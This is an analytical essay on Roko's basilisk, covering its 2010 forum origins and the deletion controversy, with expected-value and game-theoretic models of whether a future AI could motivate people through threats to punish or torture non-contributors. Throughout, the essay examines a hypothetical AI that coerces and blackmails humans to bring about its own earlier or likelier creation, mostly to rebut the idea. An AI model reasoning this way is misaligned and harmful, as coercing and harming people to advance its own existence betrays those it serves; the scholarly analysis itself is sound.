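# Whether a threat of punishment can speed up the construction of an AI, and whether the AI would have reason to carry it out

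## Roko's argument of 2010 and the terms it uses

Roko's basilisk is an argument about artificial intelligence that a forum user called Roko published in July 2010. He suggested that a benevolent future AI might punish people who had known it was possible and had not helped to create it, because the expectation of punishment would lead people to help. The name comes from the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely hearing the argument would expose a person to the punishment if the argument were sound. Most of its first readers thought it failed. People still discuss it partly because of how the forum handled it, and partly because it raises the difficult question of why anyone would carry out a threat that has already failed to work.

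The forum was Less Wrong, a site about reasoning, decision-making and AI that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded the year before. Many of its members expected that a machine far more intelligent than any human would one day either destroy humanity or make its future extremely good, and that money for the right research could make the good outcome more likely. They called dangers that could end humanity "existential risks", and the arrival of such a machine, if it turned out well, a "positive singularity". The research organization closest to the forum was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

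Roko arrived at the basilisk through a complaint about incentives. On 22 July 2010, in *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden*, he wrote that markets pay people for doing what benefits others, so even selfish people serve the general good, but no comparable system rewards donors for choosing the most effective charity. Serious donors might even end up worse off, he thought, because friends find them odd and partners resent the sacrifice. The next day he posted a sequel, "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". One passage in it describes the basilisk, in which a threat of punishment would supply the missing incentive.

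### The argument in four premises

The post disappeared from the forum within hours, but *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, quotes the post's central paragraph at some length. RationalWiki is a sceptics' wiki hostile to much of Less Wrong's thinking. Roko's argument has four premises.

1. A good AI would want its own creation to have been likelier, or to have come sooner. Roko's surviving words concern likelihood: more donations would "increase the chances of a positive singularity". The idea that the AI would want to exist as soon as possible is a paraphrase by later writers, among them the editors of the wiki on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety.

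2. People who expect punishment for not helping will help more. Roko wrote that the prospect "would act as an incentive to get people to donate more".

3. The AI may therefore have "precommitted" to punish, which is to say that it may have bound itself in advance to do so. The people he had in mind were potential donors who knew about existential risks and gave less than "100% of their disposable incomes" to reducing them.

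4. People who have thought about this possibility are the likeliest to suffer. Somebody who reasons from the threat and gives more in order to escape it has shown that threats move him, and this, Roko wrote, makes the AI "even more likely to want to punish" him. Roko also had another reason, according to the wiki on the Alignment Forum: such a person has a better chance of simulating the AI's source code in his head.

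Popular versions of Roko's argument leave out several details of the original. He imagined a living hell for perhaps "the least generous half" of the people already working or giving to reduce existential risk, and a future of "fun and plenty" for everyone who had ignored the problem. He called this only an "ominous possibility", although a few months later he put the probability at something like 1 in 500, which is high for a danger of that size.

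The "trick" in the title was a way for donors to avoid punishment. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a chance event occurs in some branch of reality, so a person who buys a lottery ticket wins in at least one branch. Roko suggested that if this person has firmly resolved to give all his winnings to the cause, he has done his part and the AI has no reason to punish him. When a commenter asked Roko whether he was really doing this, he answered "sure". Later discussion has mostly ignored the proposal, and the basilisk does not depend on it.

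Nearly all the difficulty is in the third premise. An AI could accept that threats motivate people and that more donations would have been good, and still have no reason to punish anybody. Roko uses the word "precommitted" to fill this gap, but his paragraph doesn't explain how an AI could commit itself towards people who made their choices before it existed.

### What Roko concluded

Roko concluded from the argument that nobody should build an AI of this kind. He did not offer it as a reason to donate. In the comments under the post, he proposed replacing the goal that Yudkowsky had suggested for a safe AI with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers". He was trying to refute that goal, reasoning that a supposedly ideal goal must be flawed if it leads an AI to torment the people who tried hardest to bring it about.

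Many retellings reverse Roko's point. RationalWiki's article presents the basilisk as pressing people to fund AI research out of fear, and compares it to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that one should live as a believer because disbelief risks so great a loss. Further down, the same article correctly reports that Roko wrote partly to expose a flaw in the proposed goal.

In October 2015 Rob Bensinger, a contributor to Less Wrong, tried to correct accounts of Roko's argument. He pointed out that a person who asserts "If we build this AI, it will punish us" may conclude either "so we had better help" or "so we had better not build it". Roko concluded the second. Bensinger recalled that when a commenter in the original thread objected that threats of torture would sooner bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's door than donations, Roko replied that he was on the side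 of the mob. Bensinger also observed that writers who described the basilisk as a fundraising argument never cited anyone who had used it to raise funds.

The correction is right about Roko's conclusion, but he was still worried enough about the threat to propose a way to escape it. In December 2010 he wrote that he wished he had never come across the ideas behind the threat. His fear of the AI was consistent with his opposition to building it.

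Yudkowsky replied angrily. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), by the anthropologist Beth Singler, dates his reply to 24 July. He deleted the post and its comments, citing the distress of some readers among other reasons, and then banned the subject from the site. Outsiders took the ban as evidence that Less Wrong's members believed the argument, and because they could not discuss it there, RationalWiki became the main source on it for several years. Yudkowsky later explained that he had thought Roko's version obviously wrong but had worried that an unknown variant might work. He also called the deletion "a huge mistake". The ban ended in October 2015, when the site published a wiki page on the affair.

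### Good outcomes, and the goal Roko gave the AI

Roko conceded that the punishment would be unjust, but called it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian". Utilitarianism is the ethical view that what matters is the total of good and bad results for everyone affected, with each person's welfare counting equally. In its simplest version, an act is right if no available alternative would have a better total. Harm to one person always counts against an act, but a large enough benefit to others can outweigh it, and desert and fairness matter only through their effects. Roko was relying on this feature, since on this view punishing a thousand people could be right if it appreciably raised the chance that billions would live well.

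Nobody knows for certain what an act will lead to, so utilitarians usually judge an act by its expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. A 1 in 100 chance of saving a thousand people has an expected value of ten lives, the same as saving ten people for certain.

A commenter on Roko's post thought that even one in a billion was too high a probability for the AI Roko described. Roko replied that 10<sup>50</sup> lives were at stake, counting everyone who might live if humanity survived and spread. With that figure, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth 10<sup>48</sup> expected lives, and multiplying by one in a billion still leaves 10<sup>39</sup>. Roko took this to show that a tiny probability was no obstacle. The result is at least as good a reason to distrust the calculation, because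 the same multiplication works for any other AI one can imagine, including one that punishes the people who did help. Yudkowsky argued in the original discussion that an opposing AI was just as easy to postulate.

Roko assumed that the AI would follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", or CEV, an idea of Yudkowsky's. Under CEV, a powerful machine should work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, to the extent that their wishes would agree, and act on that. People should not try to give it a finished list of human values, because any list they wrote today would contain their present mistakes. Roko did not assume that the AI would be a utilitarian, but he claimed that an AI with this goal would reason about punishment as a utilitarian does.

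An AI built on CEV would probably not carry out the punishment. Most people object to torture, and more knowledge and reflection would probably not remove the objection. Yudkowsky said it had been obvious to him that no AI built on CEV would do such a thing. But the argument doesn't need CEV. It needs only an outcome-optimising AI, meaning one that chooses whatever it expects to lead to the best total results, as a utilitarian would. If such an AI would have no reason to punish, neither would one with ordinary human scruples.

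### Threats and commitments

A threat is a statement or policy of the form "if you do not do what I want, I will do something you dislike." A promise offers something you like if you do what I want. The target of a threat is the person it is meant to influence. In Roko's case, the targets are people alive before the AI, and the threat is meant to make them contribute. A contribution is money or work that brings the AI's construction forward or makes it more likely to go well. Follow-through is carrying out the threatened punishment on a target who has not contributed. Roko's paragraph contains no promise, because people who contribute enough are only spared the punishment.

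Someone whose promise works must then keep it, because the other party has done his share, whereas someone who makes a threat has to carry it out only if it fails. Threats therefore look like an easy way to influence people, but they are also hard to believe, because the person making the threat would have to take on the burden of punishing someone after the threat had already failed.

A threat is credible if its target has good reason to expect it to be carried out. Suppose a lender threatens to sue a borrower who owes him £100 and will not pay unless forced to. Suing would cost the lender £300 in fees and recover the £100, leaving him £200 worse off than if he dropped the matter. This is also the last loan he will ever make, so he has no reputation to protect. The threat is not credible, and a borrower who can work this out will not be frightened.

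The lender can fix this by signing a contract with a third party before the debt falls due, under which he forfeits £500 if the borrower defaults and he does not sue. He shows the borrower the contract. If the borrower then defaults, suing costs the lender £200 and not suing costs him £500, so he will sue. Such a contract is a commitment, meaning a step taken in advance that removes the option of not following through or attaches a penalty to it. The lender gains £100 if the borrower pays and loses £200 if he does not, so in expected value the contract is worth signing when the chance of payment is above two in three.

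Before the fact, while the borrower has yet to choose, a policy of suing can be worth having because it may influence what he does. After the fact, once he has defaulted, suing can no longer affect his choice and is simply a loss, which the lender accepts only because the forfeit would be a bigger one. Yudkowsky's most direct objection to the basilisk is a judgement after the fact: once the AI exists, punishing people for what they did earlier uses up resources and gains it nothing.

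Unlike the AI in Roko's argument, the lender can sign his contract and show it to the borrower before the borrower decides. The AI does not yet exist when its targets decide, so they would have to work out for themselves that it will one day be built, that it will be committed to punishing them, and that it will keep to the commitment. Roko saw that such a threat could not work through ordinary cause and effect. He wrote that an AI following CEV might behave this way "if it were an acausal decision-maker", an agent that takes account of how others predict its choices even when nothing it does can physically affect them.

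Roko's argument thus raises two questions, which his word "precommitted" does not distinguish. The first is whether people who live before the AI would contribute more because they expect it to punish them otherwise. The second is whether the AI would carry out the threat against those who did not contribute. Either could happen without the other, since a donor might give everything he has out of fear of an AI that never punishes anyone, and an AI might be firmly bound to punish people who had never thought about it.

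## What earlier construction is worth to an AI that counts outcomes

Both questions assume that the AI would want people's contributions. An AI that optimises outcomes would value those contributions by how much worse the world would be without them.

### Lives lost to delay

The simplest estimate of what earlier construction is worth counts the deaths it would prevent. The RationalWiki article *Roko's basilisk* attributes the AI's motive to the 150,000 or more people who die each day it does not exist. Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, give 63 million deaths for 2025, or about 172,600 a day. If an AI could prevent all of them, a donor who brought its arrival forward by one hour would save about 7,200 people.

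Such an AI would need time to get its treatments to everyone, but if the work takes ten years whenever it starts, starting a day earlier still brings every later stage forward by a day. The estimate is lower if there are deaths the AI could not prevent. If it could prevent only half of all deaths, a day's delay would result in about 86,000 more deaths.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) arrived at a vastly larger loss in *Astronomical Waste* by counting people who never come to exist. He argued that an advanced civilization could settle other star systems and support enormous numbers of happy lives there. A total utilitarian counts every worthwhile life as a gain, even if the person would not otherwise have existed, so on this view each year that settlement is delayed loses a year of such lives.

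Bostrom took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. He used others' estimates that a civilization could perform 10<sup>42</sup> computing operations per second for each star and that a human brain performs about 10<sup>17</sup>. Dividing the first by the second gives 10<sup>25</sup> simulated minds per star, or 10<sup>38</sup> for the supercluster. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means 10<sup>38</sup> fewer lives, or roughly 10<sup>29</sup> for each second.

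For readers who doubt that a simulated mind would be a person, Bostrom made a second estimate using biological humans. With ten billion of them around each star, it comes to 10<sup>23</sup> potential lives lost per century of delay, or more than ten trillion per second. He did not insist on either estimate, only that the loss is huge. But the calculations count people who never exist, not people who die, so they matter only to someone who thinks the world is worse when a happy person fails to come into existence, which many people deny.

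### Speed against safety

Bostrom concluded that making sure humanity eventually settles the stars matters more than settling them as soon as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent lasts years or decades. He concluded that reducing the risk that humanity never settles the stars by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

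Suppose the settled future lasts one billion years and each year of it is equally good. Starting a year late loses one billionth of the total. Adding one percentage point to the risk of extinction loses one hundredth of the total in expectation, which is as much as starting ten million years late. On the flesh-and-blood estimate, the year's delay loses 10<sup>21</sup> lives and the added risk loses 10<sup>28</sup> in expectation.

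The number of lives per second cancels out of this comparison, so it hardly matters whether Bostrom's estimates about stars and brains are right. The comparison depends on how long the future is and on counting its distant years as fully as the near ones. If a year's value shrank by 1 per cent for each year of waiting, a percentage point of risk would be equivalent to only about one year of delay. Bostrom notes that utilitarians commonly reject such discounting.

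The phrase "astronomical waste", from Bostrom's title, has moved closer in meaning to his conclusion. According to *Astronomical waste*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, later writers usually use it to mean the loss from humanity never spreading into space, whereas Bostrom meant the loss from its spreading late.

### Counting only people who already exist

Speed matters much more on a "person-affecting" view, which Bostrom also considered in 2003. On this view, our obligations are to people who exist now or who will come to exist, and a life that never begins is a loss to nobody. If no one now alive could live to enjoy the settled future, extinction would cut an average of perhaps forty years from each existing life, a great disaster but one comparable in scale to world poverty and disease. If some living people could reach that future, they would have an enormous amount to gain,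 but only if they stayed alive until it came, so old age would be as much of an obstacle as catastrophe.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) worked out this view in detail for AI far more capable than any human. He assumed that people have on average 40 years left to live, and that a successful AI would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch the AI now or never, and it has a chance *x* of killing everyone, launching gives people more expected years when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

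People can also wait while researchers make the AI safer, so Bostrom next asked how long a wait is worthwhile. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and *r* the rate at which safety work shrinks it. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> be the yearly death rate before the AI (1/40) and *m*<sub>1</sub> the rate after it (1/1,400). The wait that gives people the most expected years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) ],

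or no wait at all if this comes out negative. Roughly, people should hold off for as long as another year of safety work removes more risk of dying in a catastrophe than the year adds in ordinary deaths.

The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* apply this rule to many cases. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch by the rule is immediately when the initial risk is 5 per cent, after eight months when it is 20 per cent, and after 9.4 years when it is 50 per cent. In the last case, the launch would still carry about a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone. Bostrom also expected safety work to go fastest once researchers had the finished system to study, so in many of his later models the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely.

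The model probably overestimates the harm of waiting over the first few years. It assumes that 1 in 40 people, or 2.5 per cent, die each year, but the actual rate is under 0.8 per cent (63 million deaths among 8.2 billion people). Bostrom chose the higher rate because it gives the right average for remaining years of life, but most deaths occur in old age, and many people could wait a decade with little risk of dying.

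Critics objected more to the ethical assumption than to the arithmetic. Some readers discussing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on Less Wrong pointed out that people alive today also care about their children and about humanity's survival, which a count of their own years leaves out. Bostrom replied there that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct all things considered, and had wanted to see what one part of a more complicated ethics implies. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström read the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he called "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

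Bostrom left the total utilitarian's timing for later work, but it can be roughly estimated. If the initial risk is again 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, and the future lasts one billion years, waiting is worthwhile until another year of safety work removes less than about one billionth of risk. That takes some 170 years instead of 9.4.

This assumes that nothing else threatens humanity before the AI is built. With a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of extinction from some other cause, the best wait drops to about 38 years, and the remaining risk from the AI is then just under 1 per cent. Building the AI sooner can therefore make humanity safer, if the AI would protect people from other dangers. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the same two kinds of risk and was surprised how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent.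 He added that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk.

### Threats that cause haste

A threat may get the AI built sooner but less safely. For people already alive, getting the AI a year earlier justifies an added extinction risk of at most about 1 in 130, because that is the share of them who die each year. For a total utilitarian, if the future would last a billion years and there were no other dangers, the same year justifies an added risk of one in a billion.

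Suppose fear of punishment leads people to build the AI a year earlier, but in their hurry they skip some tests and raise the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000. Existing people gain on balance, but by a total utilitarian's count the loss is 100,000 times the gain. An AI that counted outcomes as a total utilitarian does would have no reason to want people to act on such a threat, and their doing so would also have made the AI less likely to exist.

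This objection applies less to Roko's own version, in which the donations were meant to reduce existential risk, than to later popular versions, in which the AI wants to exist as soon as possible. By Bostrom's estimate, a donation that cut the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would do as much good as building the AI ten years earlier.

By 2026 some leading AI developers were themselves calling for slower development. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slower progress in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. Sam Altman of its competitor OpenAI agreed, according to *The Indian Express* (*Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Amodei thought that an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the danger. If a two-year delay lowered the risk by even two percentage points, it would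 be worthwhile whether one counts future generations or only people now alive.

### Goals that include the past

Donors and developers make these calculations before the AI exists, while they can still shorten or avoid a delay. The AI would look back on a delay that was already over, and whether it would care depends on what its goal covers.

Suppose an AI arrives in 2060 but could have arrived in 2050. At today's rate, about 630 million people died in that decade. An AI with a whole-history goal ranks complete histories of the world, including the past. It regards a history without those deaths as better, so it has a stake in its own earlier arrival. An AI with a forward-looking goal ranks only the ways the world might continue from the moment of its decision. It would work just as hard to prevent deaths in 2061, but deaths in 2055 don't affect its ranking, so it has no stake in having arrived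 earlier.

Utilitarians seldom need to say whether their goal covers all of history or only the future. Bostrom's 2003 argument required a measure of value "not relativized to a particular point in time". He was ruling out discounts on the future, though the phrase sounds like a goal that covers all of history. In a footnote he allowed that effects on the well-being of past people could in principle matter morally, but said that in practice they would probably be small or zero.

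An AI whose goal covers all of history and an AI whose goal covers only the future would normally make the same choices. The past is the same whatever anyone does now, so counting it adds an equal amount to the value of every option. The choices could differ only if the AI believed that its present decision had some bearing on what people did before it existed, which is why Roko needed the idea of an acausal decision-maker.

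Even a whole-history goal may not give the AI the motive that Roko described. By the time the AI could punish anyone, the good outcome that Roko's donors were meant to make likelier would already have happened. Looking back from 2060, the AI would count the deaths of the 2050s as a loss, but a risk of extinction that never materialised took no lives. The AI could therefore wish that it had been built sooner, but it would have no similar reason to wish that its creation had been likelier, unless it judged the matter before the fact, across all the ways that history might have gone. Bostrom argues that safety matters far more than speed, but to an AI judging after the fact, only speed would still have value.

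## How a threat could move people before the AI exists

People who could speed up the AI's construction choose whether to help before the AI exists, so a threat can influence them only through what they expect the AI to do.

### When contributing costs less than the risk

Take a target who cares only about what happens to herself. Contributing costs her *c*, in money or time or whatever else she gives up. If she does not contribute, she suffers a harm *D*, provided that the AI arrives and that it follows through on its threat. Let *p* be the probability she gives to its arrival, and *f* her credence that it would follow through if it did arrive. Her expected loss from not contributing is *p* × *f* × *D*, so she does better to contribute when

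*p* × *f* × *D* > *c*.

Suppose that contributing would lower her welfare by 10 units and the punishment would lower it by 50. If she is certain that the AI will arrive, *f*, the probability that it follows through, must be above 0.2 to persuade her, because a 20% chance of losing 50 is as bad as a certain loss of 10. If the probability of arrival is 0.5, *f* must be above 0.4. If it is 0.1, even certain follow-through isn't enough, because her expected loss is only 5. The punishment would then have to lower her welfare by more than 100, and popular versions of the basilisk usually involve much worse, such as endless torture.

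The formula assumes that people who contribute are safe from punishment. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, point out that a successful blackmailer must convince the victim that he will harm her if she refuses and will not if she complies. If *g* is the chance that the AI would punish her even if she contributed, the condition becomes *p* × (*f* − *g*) × *D* > *c*. If the AI is certain to arrive, *f* is 0.5 and *g* is 0.3, the expected benefit of contributing is 10, which does not exceed *c*. People therefore have less reason to help an AI they think might be cruel or careless than one they trust to spare contributors.

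In Roko's version, the AI would punish perhaps the least generous half of the donors. No donor knows what the others will give, so none could be sure of being safe. Miller and colleagues describe a classroom game with a similar rule. Lord Voldemort destroys the remaining food of a city close to famine, then offers to free from hunger the 70 per cent of citizens who mutilate themselves the most. Competition drives nearly everyone either to accept death or to stop just short of it. Donors who knew the AI would rank them would each want to give slightly more than the median donor, and their gifts could rise until escaping punishment was hardly better than suffering it. This might raise far more money than a fixed demand, but half the donors would still face punishment however much they all gave.

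### A private penalty for a shared benefit

People might need a threat to help build even an AI that would do a lot of good, because the benefits would go to everybody, including those who had paid nothing. Suppose that a contribution costing 10 units produces benefits worth 8,000, spread evenly over eight billion people. The contributor's own share is a millionth of a unit. A utilitarian would contribute because the total benefit exceeds the cost, but someone who considered only her own interests would keep her money and enjoy her share of what others had paid for. Economists call this free riding. If everyone does it, nobody gets anything, even though each person would receive 8,000 if everyone paid 10.

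Governments deal with free riding on roads and armies by collecting taxes. One person's tax makes no noticeable difference to the army, but she has a strong reason to pay it because she would be fined otherwise. The basilisk would likewise give a self-interested person a reason to contribute, however little her contribution achieved, because she would lose 50 if she refused. Roko thought altruists lacked this incentive. It would add little for a perfect altruist, who would contribute anyway.

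RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* reports an objection by the novelist Charles Stross, who pointed out that if the AI develops by repeatedly improving a simple "seed" program, people alive today will have contributed only very indirectly to its existence. Holding one of them responsible for its lateness would be like punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for having children. This is a good reason not to blame people alive today, but a penalty can motivate people who don't deserve it. The more important problem is that the AI has little to gain from frightening people whose contributions hardly affect when it arrives.

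### Ten people who could build the AI

So far *p* has been a fixed number, but whether the AI arrives depends on what all the targets do. Suppose there are ten targets, and the AI will be built if at least five of them contribute. Each contributor gives up 10. If the AI is built, it will certainly inflict a loss of 50 on everyone who did not contribute. Otherwise, nobody is punished. The example leaves out, for now, any good the AI would do.

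If all ten people contribute, each loses 10. Anyone who withdrew would lose 50 instead, because the other nine would be enough to build the AI, so everyone keeps contributing. If nobody contributes, nobody loses anything. Anyone who contributed alone would lose 10 and leave the project still four contributions short, so everyone stays out. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only her own choice.

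No number in between is stable. If seven people contribute, the other three each face a loss of 50 and would rather contribute 10. If exactly five contribute, any one of them can save 10 by withdrawing, and she won't be punished because the AI won't be built without her. If fewer than five contribute, the AI won't be built anyway, so each contributor would save 10 by withdrawing.

Whether each person should contribute therefore depends on what she expects the others to do. She does better to contribute if she thinks the chance that at least five of the other nine will contribute is above 0.2. This is the earlier formula with that chance in place of *p*. Suppose she thinks each of the others will contribute with the same probability, independently of the rest. If that probability is 30 per cent, her expected loss from refusing is about 5, and she refuses. At 45 per cent it is about 19, and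 she contributes. She switches from refusing to contributing at about 37 per cent.

The threat depends on people believing that others will build the AI. All ten people would prefer that nobody contributed, but all ten may contribute because each expects the others to. If they could talk and trust one another, six of them could agree to refuse, which would make the AI impossible to build, so nobody would need to fear punishment.

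*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) analyses a related game, in which two players decide whether to press a button that sets an AI to work on improving itself. In some versions it is a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by pressing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had pressed. If the risk is large and a second press adds nothing to it, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each player does best to match the other. For example, suppose a player gains 1 point by pressing, and both players lose 1.5 points if either of them presses. A player who presses alone ends up 0.5 points worse off than if nobody had pressed. But if the other player is going to press anyway, pressing too reduces her loss from 1.5 points to 0.5. The author suggests that the natural default in such a game is to leave the button alone. Ten people who have contributed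 nothing so far are in a similar position, and something would have to persuade them that the others were about to start.

Accounts of the basilisk often supply this by assuming that the AI is certain to come. RationalWiki's article calls it "hypothetical, but inevitable", and quotes a character in the television comedy *Silicon Valley* who decides to work on an AI for that reason. In Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026), Albert Burneko says the basilisk's "basic trick" is to treat the future as settled, so that people forget they could decide together not to build such a thing. He also claims that most AI developers who warn of human extinction want the public to accept AI as inevitable. The game is no evidence for that claim about their motives, but he is right about the basilisk. Among the ten, a shared belief about whether the AI is coming can be enough to make that belief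 true.

The threat looks less like a trap if the AI would benefit each of the ten people by, say, 30, whether or not she contributed. Without a threat, ten contributions are not stable, because any one person could withdraw, keep the 30 and save her 10. The group could sustain at most five contributors, with the other five free riding. With the threat, it is stable for all ten to contribute, and each comes out 20 ahead. But it is still stable for nobody to contribute, since one person alone cannot build the AI. The threat can therefore keep people contributing only if they expect the project to succeed.

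### A threat that nobody sends

An ordinary blackmailer tells his victim what he wants and what he will do if he doesn't get it. The basilisk's targets receive no message, so they have to infer both. The Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* shows how this could work in principle with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice lives before Bob, a computer program that will do things she likes if she has left him a large sum of money and things she dislikes if she has not. She knows his exact code and is certain that he will one day exist, so she knows what he will do without being told and has a reason to leave him the money.

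In this example *p* and *f* are both 1. A real target has no code to read, so she has to guess what goal the AI will have, whether it will consider threats useful, what it will count as a contribution and how much will satisfy it. Suppose she is certain that the AI will arrive and is 70 per cent sure of each of these four guesses, given the ones before it. Then *f* is about 0.24, just above the 0.2 needed for her to give up 10 to avoid losing 50. A fifth guess of the same kind would lower *f* to about 0.17, which is below that threshold.

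Yudkowsky wrote in a 2014 comment that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to become the victim of such blackmail, even by trying. RationalWiki's article compares a human modeling a superintelligence to an ant modeling a human, and suggests that a person who tried it would be telling herself stories based on her own fears.

Such stories can still change behaviour, since a mistaken *f* affects the target's calculation just as a correct one would. How strongly people respond to punishments they cannot see is an empirical question. But fear based on a story may not lead people to do what the AI would want. One frightened person might give money to safety research, another might help a company build AI faster, and a third might try to erase all evidence of himself so that no future AI could reconstruct him. RationalWiki's article reports that some Less Wrong users tried to work out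 how to erase such evidence.

### Reasons to stay ignorant

Roko's threat applied only to people who knew about existential risk and gave too little. The restriction makes sense because a threat cannot change the behavior of someone who has never thought about the AI and so does not expect it to punish her. But it also means that learning about the threat leaves a person worse off. If the AI is certain to be built and to carry out the threat, an ignorant person loses nothing, while an informed person loses 10 by contributing or 50 by refusing. This gives people who suspect that there is something to hear a reason to stop reading, and people who have heard it a reason not to tell their friends.

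RationalWiki's article notes that many Christian and Islamic theologians have similarly held that God will save people who die without hearing of the true religion, or give them a chance to accept it, while people who heard of it and rejected it go to hell. On that view a missionary puts his listeners in danger, but he can also offer them a reward for believing, whereas Roko's argument offers none. Yudkowsky gave this as a reason for deleting the post. He said the idea could not benefit anyone who read it, so it did not matter how unlikely it was to be true.

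An AI that relied on the threat would want as many people as possible to hear of it. It could try to stop ignorance from being a loophole by also threatening those who deliberately avoided finding out, or who knew and kept quiet. But this would affect only people who already knew of the threat or suspected it.

### Opposing the AI instead

The formula gives the target two options, but she could also try to stop the AI. A commenter made this point when he told Roko that threats of torture would bring out a mob with pitchforks, and Roko agreed.

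Suppose the AI has a 0.5 probability of being built and would certainly carry out the threat. A target loses 10 by contributing and an expected 25 by doing nothing. Opposing the project loses her 4 and doesn't exempt her from punishment, so it is her best choice only if it brings the probability of the AI being built below 0.12. Very few people could manage that alone. An isolated target who believes in the threat would do better to contribute, even if she hates the AI and wishes somebody would stop it.

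A large group could bring the probability down that far, as the six refusers among the ten could. But stopping the AI would protect every target, including those who did nothing to stop it, so the opponents have a free-rider problem of their own. They could solve it by getting a government to ban the project and fine or imprison people who worked on it. Those penalties would be visible and would come within the target's lifetime, and an AI that does not exist yet cannot match them.

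People with influence over the design can escape the threat more easily, by giving the AI a different goal, as Roko proposed. Yudkowsky later wrote, in a passage that RationalWiki's article quotes, that if he had expected some design to torture people who hadn't helped, "I would just build a different AI instead". The threat is therefore weakest against the researchers and large donors who have this choice, and they are also the people whose contributions would make the most difference.

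### Punishing the dead

A target may die before the AI exists. The usual answer is that the AI could make a simulated copy of her, a computer model of her mind detailed enough to have experiences, and punish the copy. The threat would then give her a reason to contribute only if she cared what happened to the copy.

Let *a* be the probability that she lives to see the AI. Let *w* be the weight she gives to a copy's suffering compared with her own, reduced for any doubt that the AI could make a copy. The harm she counts is then *D* × [*a* + (1 − *a*) × *w*]. If she has an even chance of living long enough and gives the copy's suffering a fifth of the weight of her own, a punishment of 50 counts as 30. If the AI is certain to arrive, *f* must then be above one in three instead of one in five. If she is certain to die before then, *w* must be above 0.2, even when arrival and follow-through are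 certain.

Yudkowsky has argued that a person is a pattern of information, and that another instance of the pattern is the same person. Someone who accepts this would set *w* close to 1, unless they doubted that an accurate copy is possible. RationalWiki's article gives a serious reason for doubt: the AI would need a vast amount of detail about a dead person's brain, and that detail no longer exists.

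A threat to torture a copy of someone could worry her even if she rejected Yudkowsky's view of identity and regarded the copy as a stranger, because people also care about others. The article therefore goes too far when it claims that the whole argument becomes meaningless to anyone who rejects that view. It quotes a Reddit comment by Mitchell Porter, who imagined an AI that will torture puppies unless a man buys the complete works of the science fiction writer Robert Sheckley. This threat could worry the man if he cares about puppies. But if the target regards her copy as a stranger, the AI has no need to copy her in particular, because it could threaten any being she cares about.

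Another argument, which the article traces to a February 2010 Less Wrong post by Stuart Armstrong, is that the target may already be a copy. If there is one copy for every original and she can't tell which she is, she has an even chance of being the one the AI is about to punish. This gives her a selfish reason to worry, though Roko did not use the argument. But if she is the copy, the AI already exists, and nothing she contributes can make it arrive sooner. Her choice could affect when the AI is built only through the original, who lives earlier and reasons as she does.

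Copying also weakens the AI's motive. RationalWiki's article points out that an AI able to reconstruct the dead well enough to punish them could also reconstruct the people it arrived too late to save. An AI that arrived in 2060 instead of 2050 could then bring back many of the people who died in between, so their deaths would give it much less reason to want to have come sooner. If copies do not count as the people they resemble, those deaths are a real loss, but then the AI cannot punish a dead target either. This argument does not affect Bostrom's calculation of astronomical waste, which counts lives that never begin.

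### Rival AIs and Pascal's wager

Another AI might make the opposite threat. Roth (2022), in *Roko’s Wager*, tells a short story in which the basilisk takes its revenge on the people who helped to create it, because they brought it into a world of boredom and pain. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>1</sub> be the probabilities of arrival and follow-through for an AI that punishes people who do not contribute, and *p*<sub>2</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub> those for an AI that punishes people who do. If both would inflict the same harm, the incentive to contribute is

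(*p*<sub>1</sub> × *f*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub> × *f*<sub>2</sub>) × *D*.

Suppose that Roko's AI has a 0.5 chance of arriving, its opposite has a 0.4 chance, and both are certain to carry out their threats. The target's expected loss is 25 if she refuses and 30 if she contributes. The 30 consists of 10 from contributing itself and 20 from expected punishment. She therefore refuses, even though Roko's AI is the more likely of the two. The opposing threat has reduced her incentive to contribute from 25 to 5, which is less than the 10 she would lose by contributing.

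A rival doesn't cancel the incentive if each AI instead punishes everyone who did not contribute to it in particular, as two competing projects might. The target's expected loss is then 45 if she gives nothing, 30 if she gives only to the likelier AI, and 20 if she gives to both, so she does best by giving to both. But if each AI demands all of her disposable income, as Roko's did, she cannot satisfy both, and her best option is to give to the likelier one.

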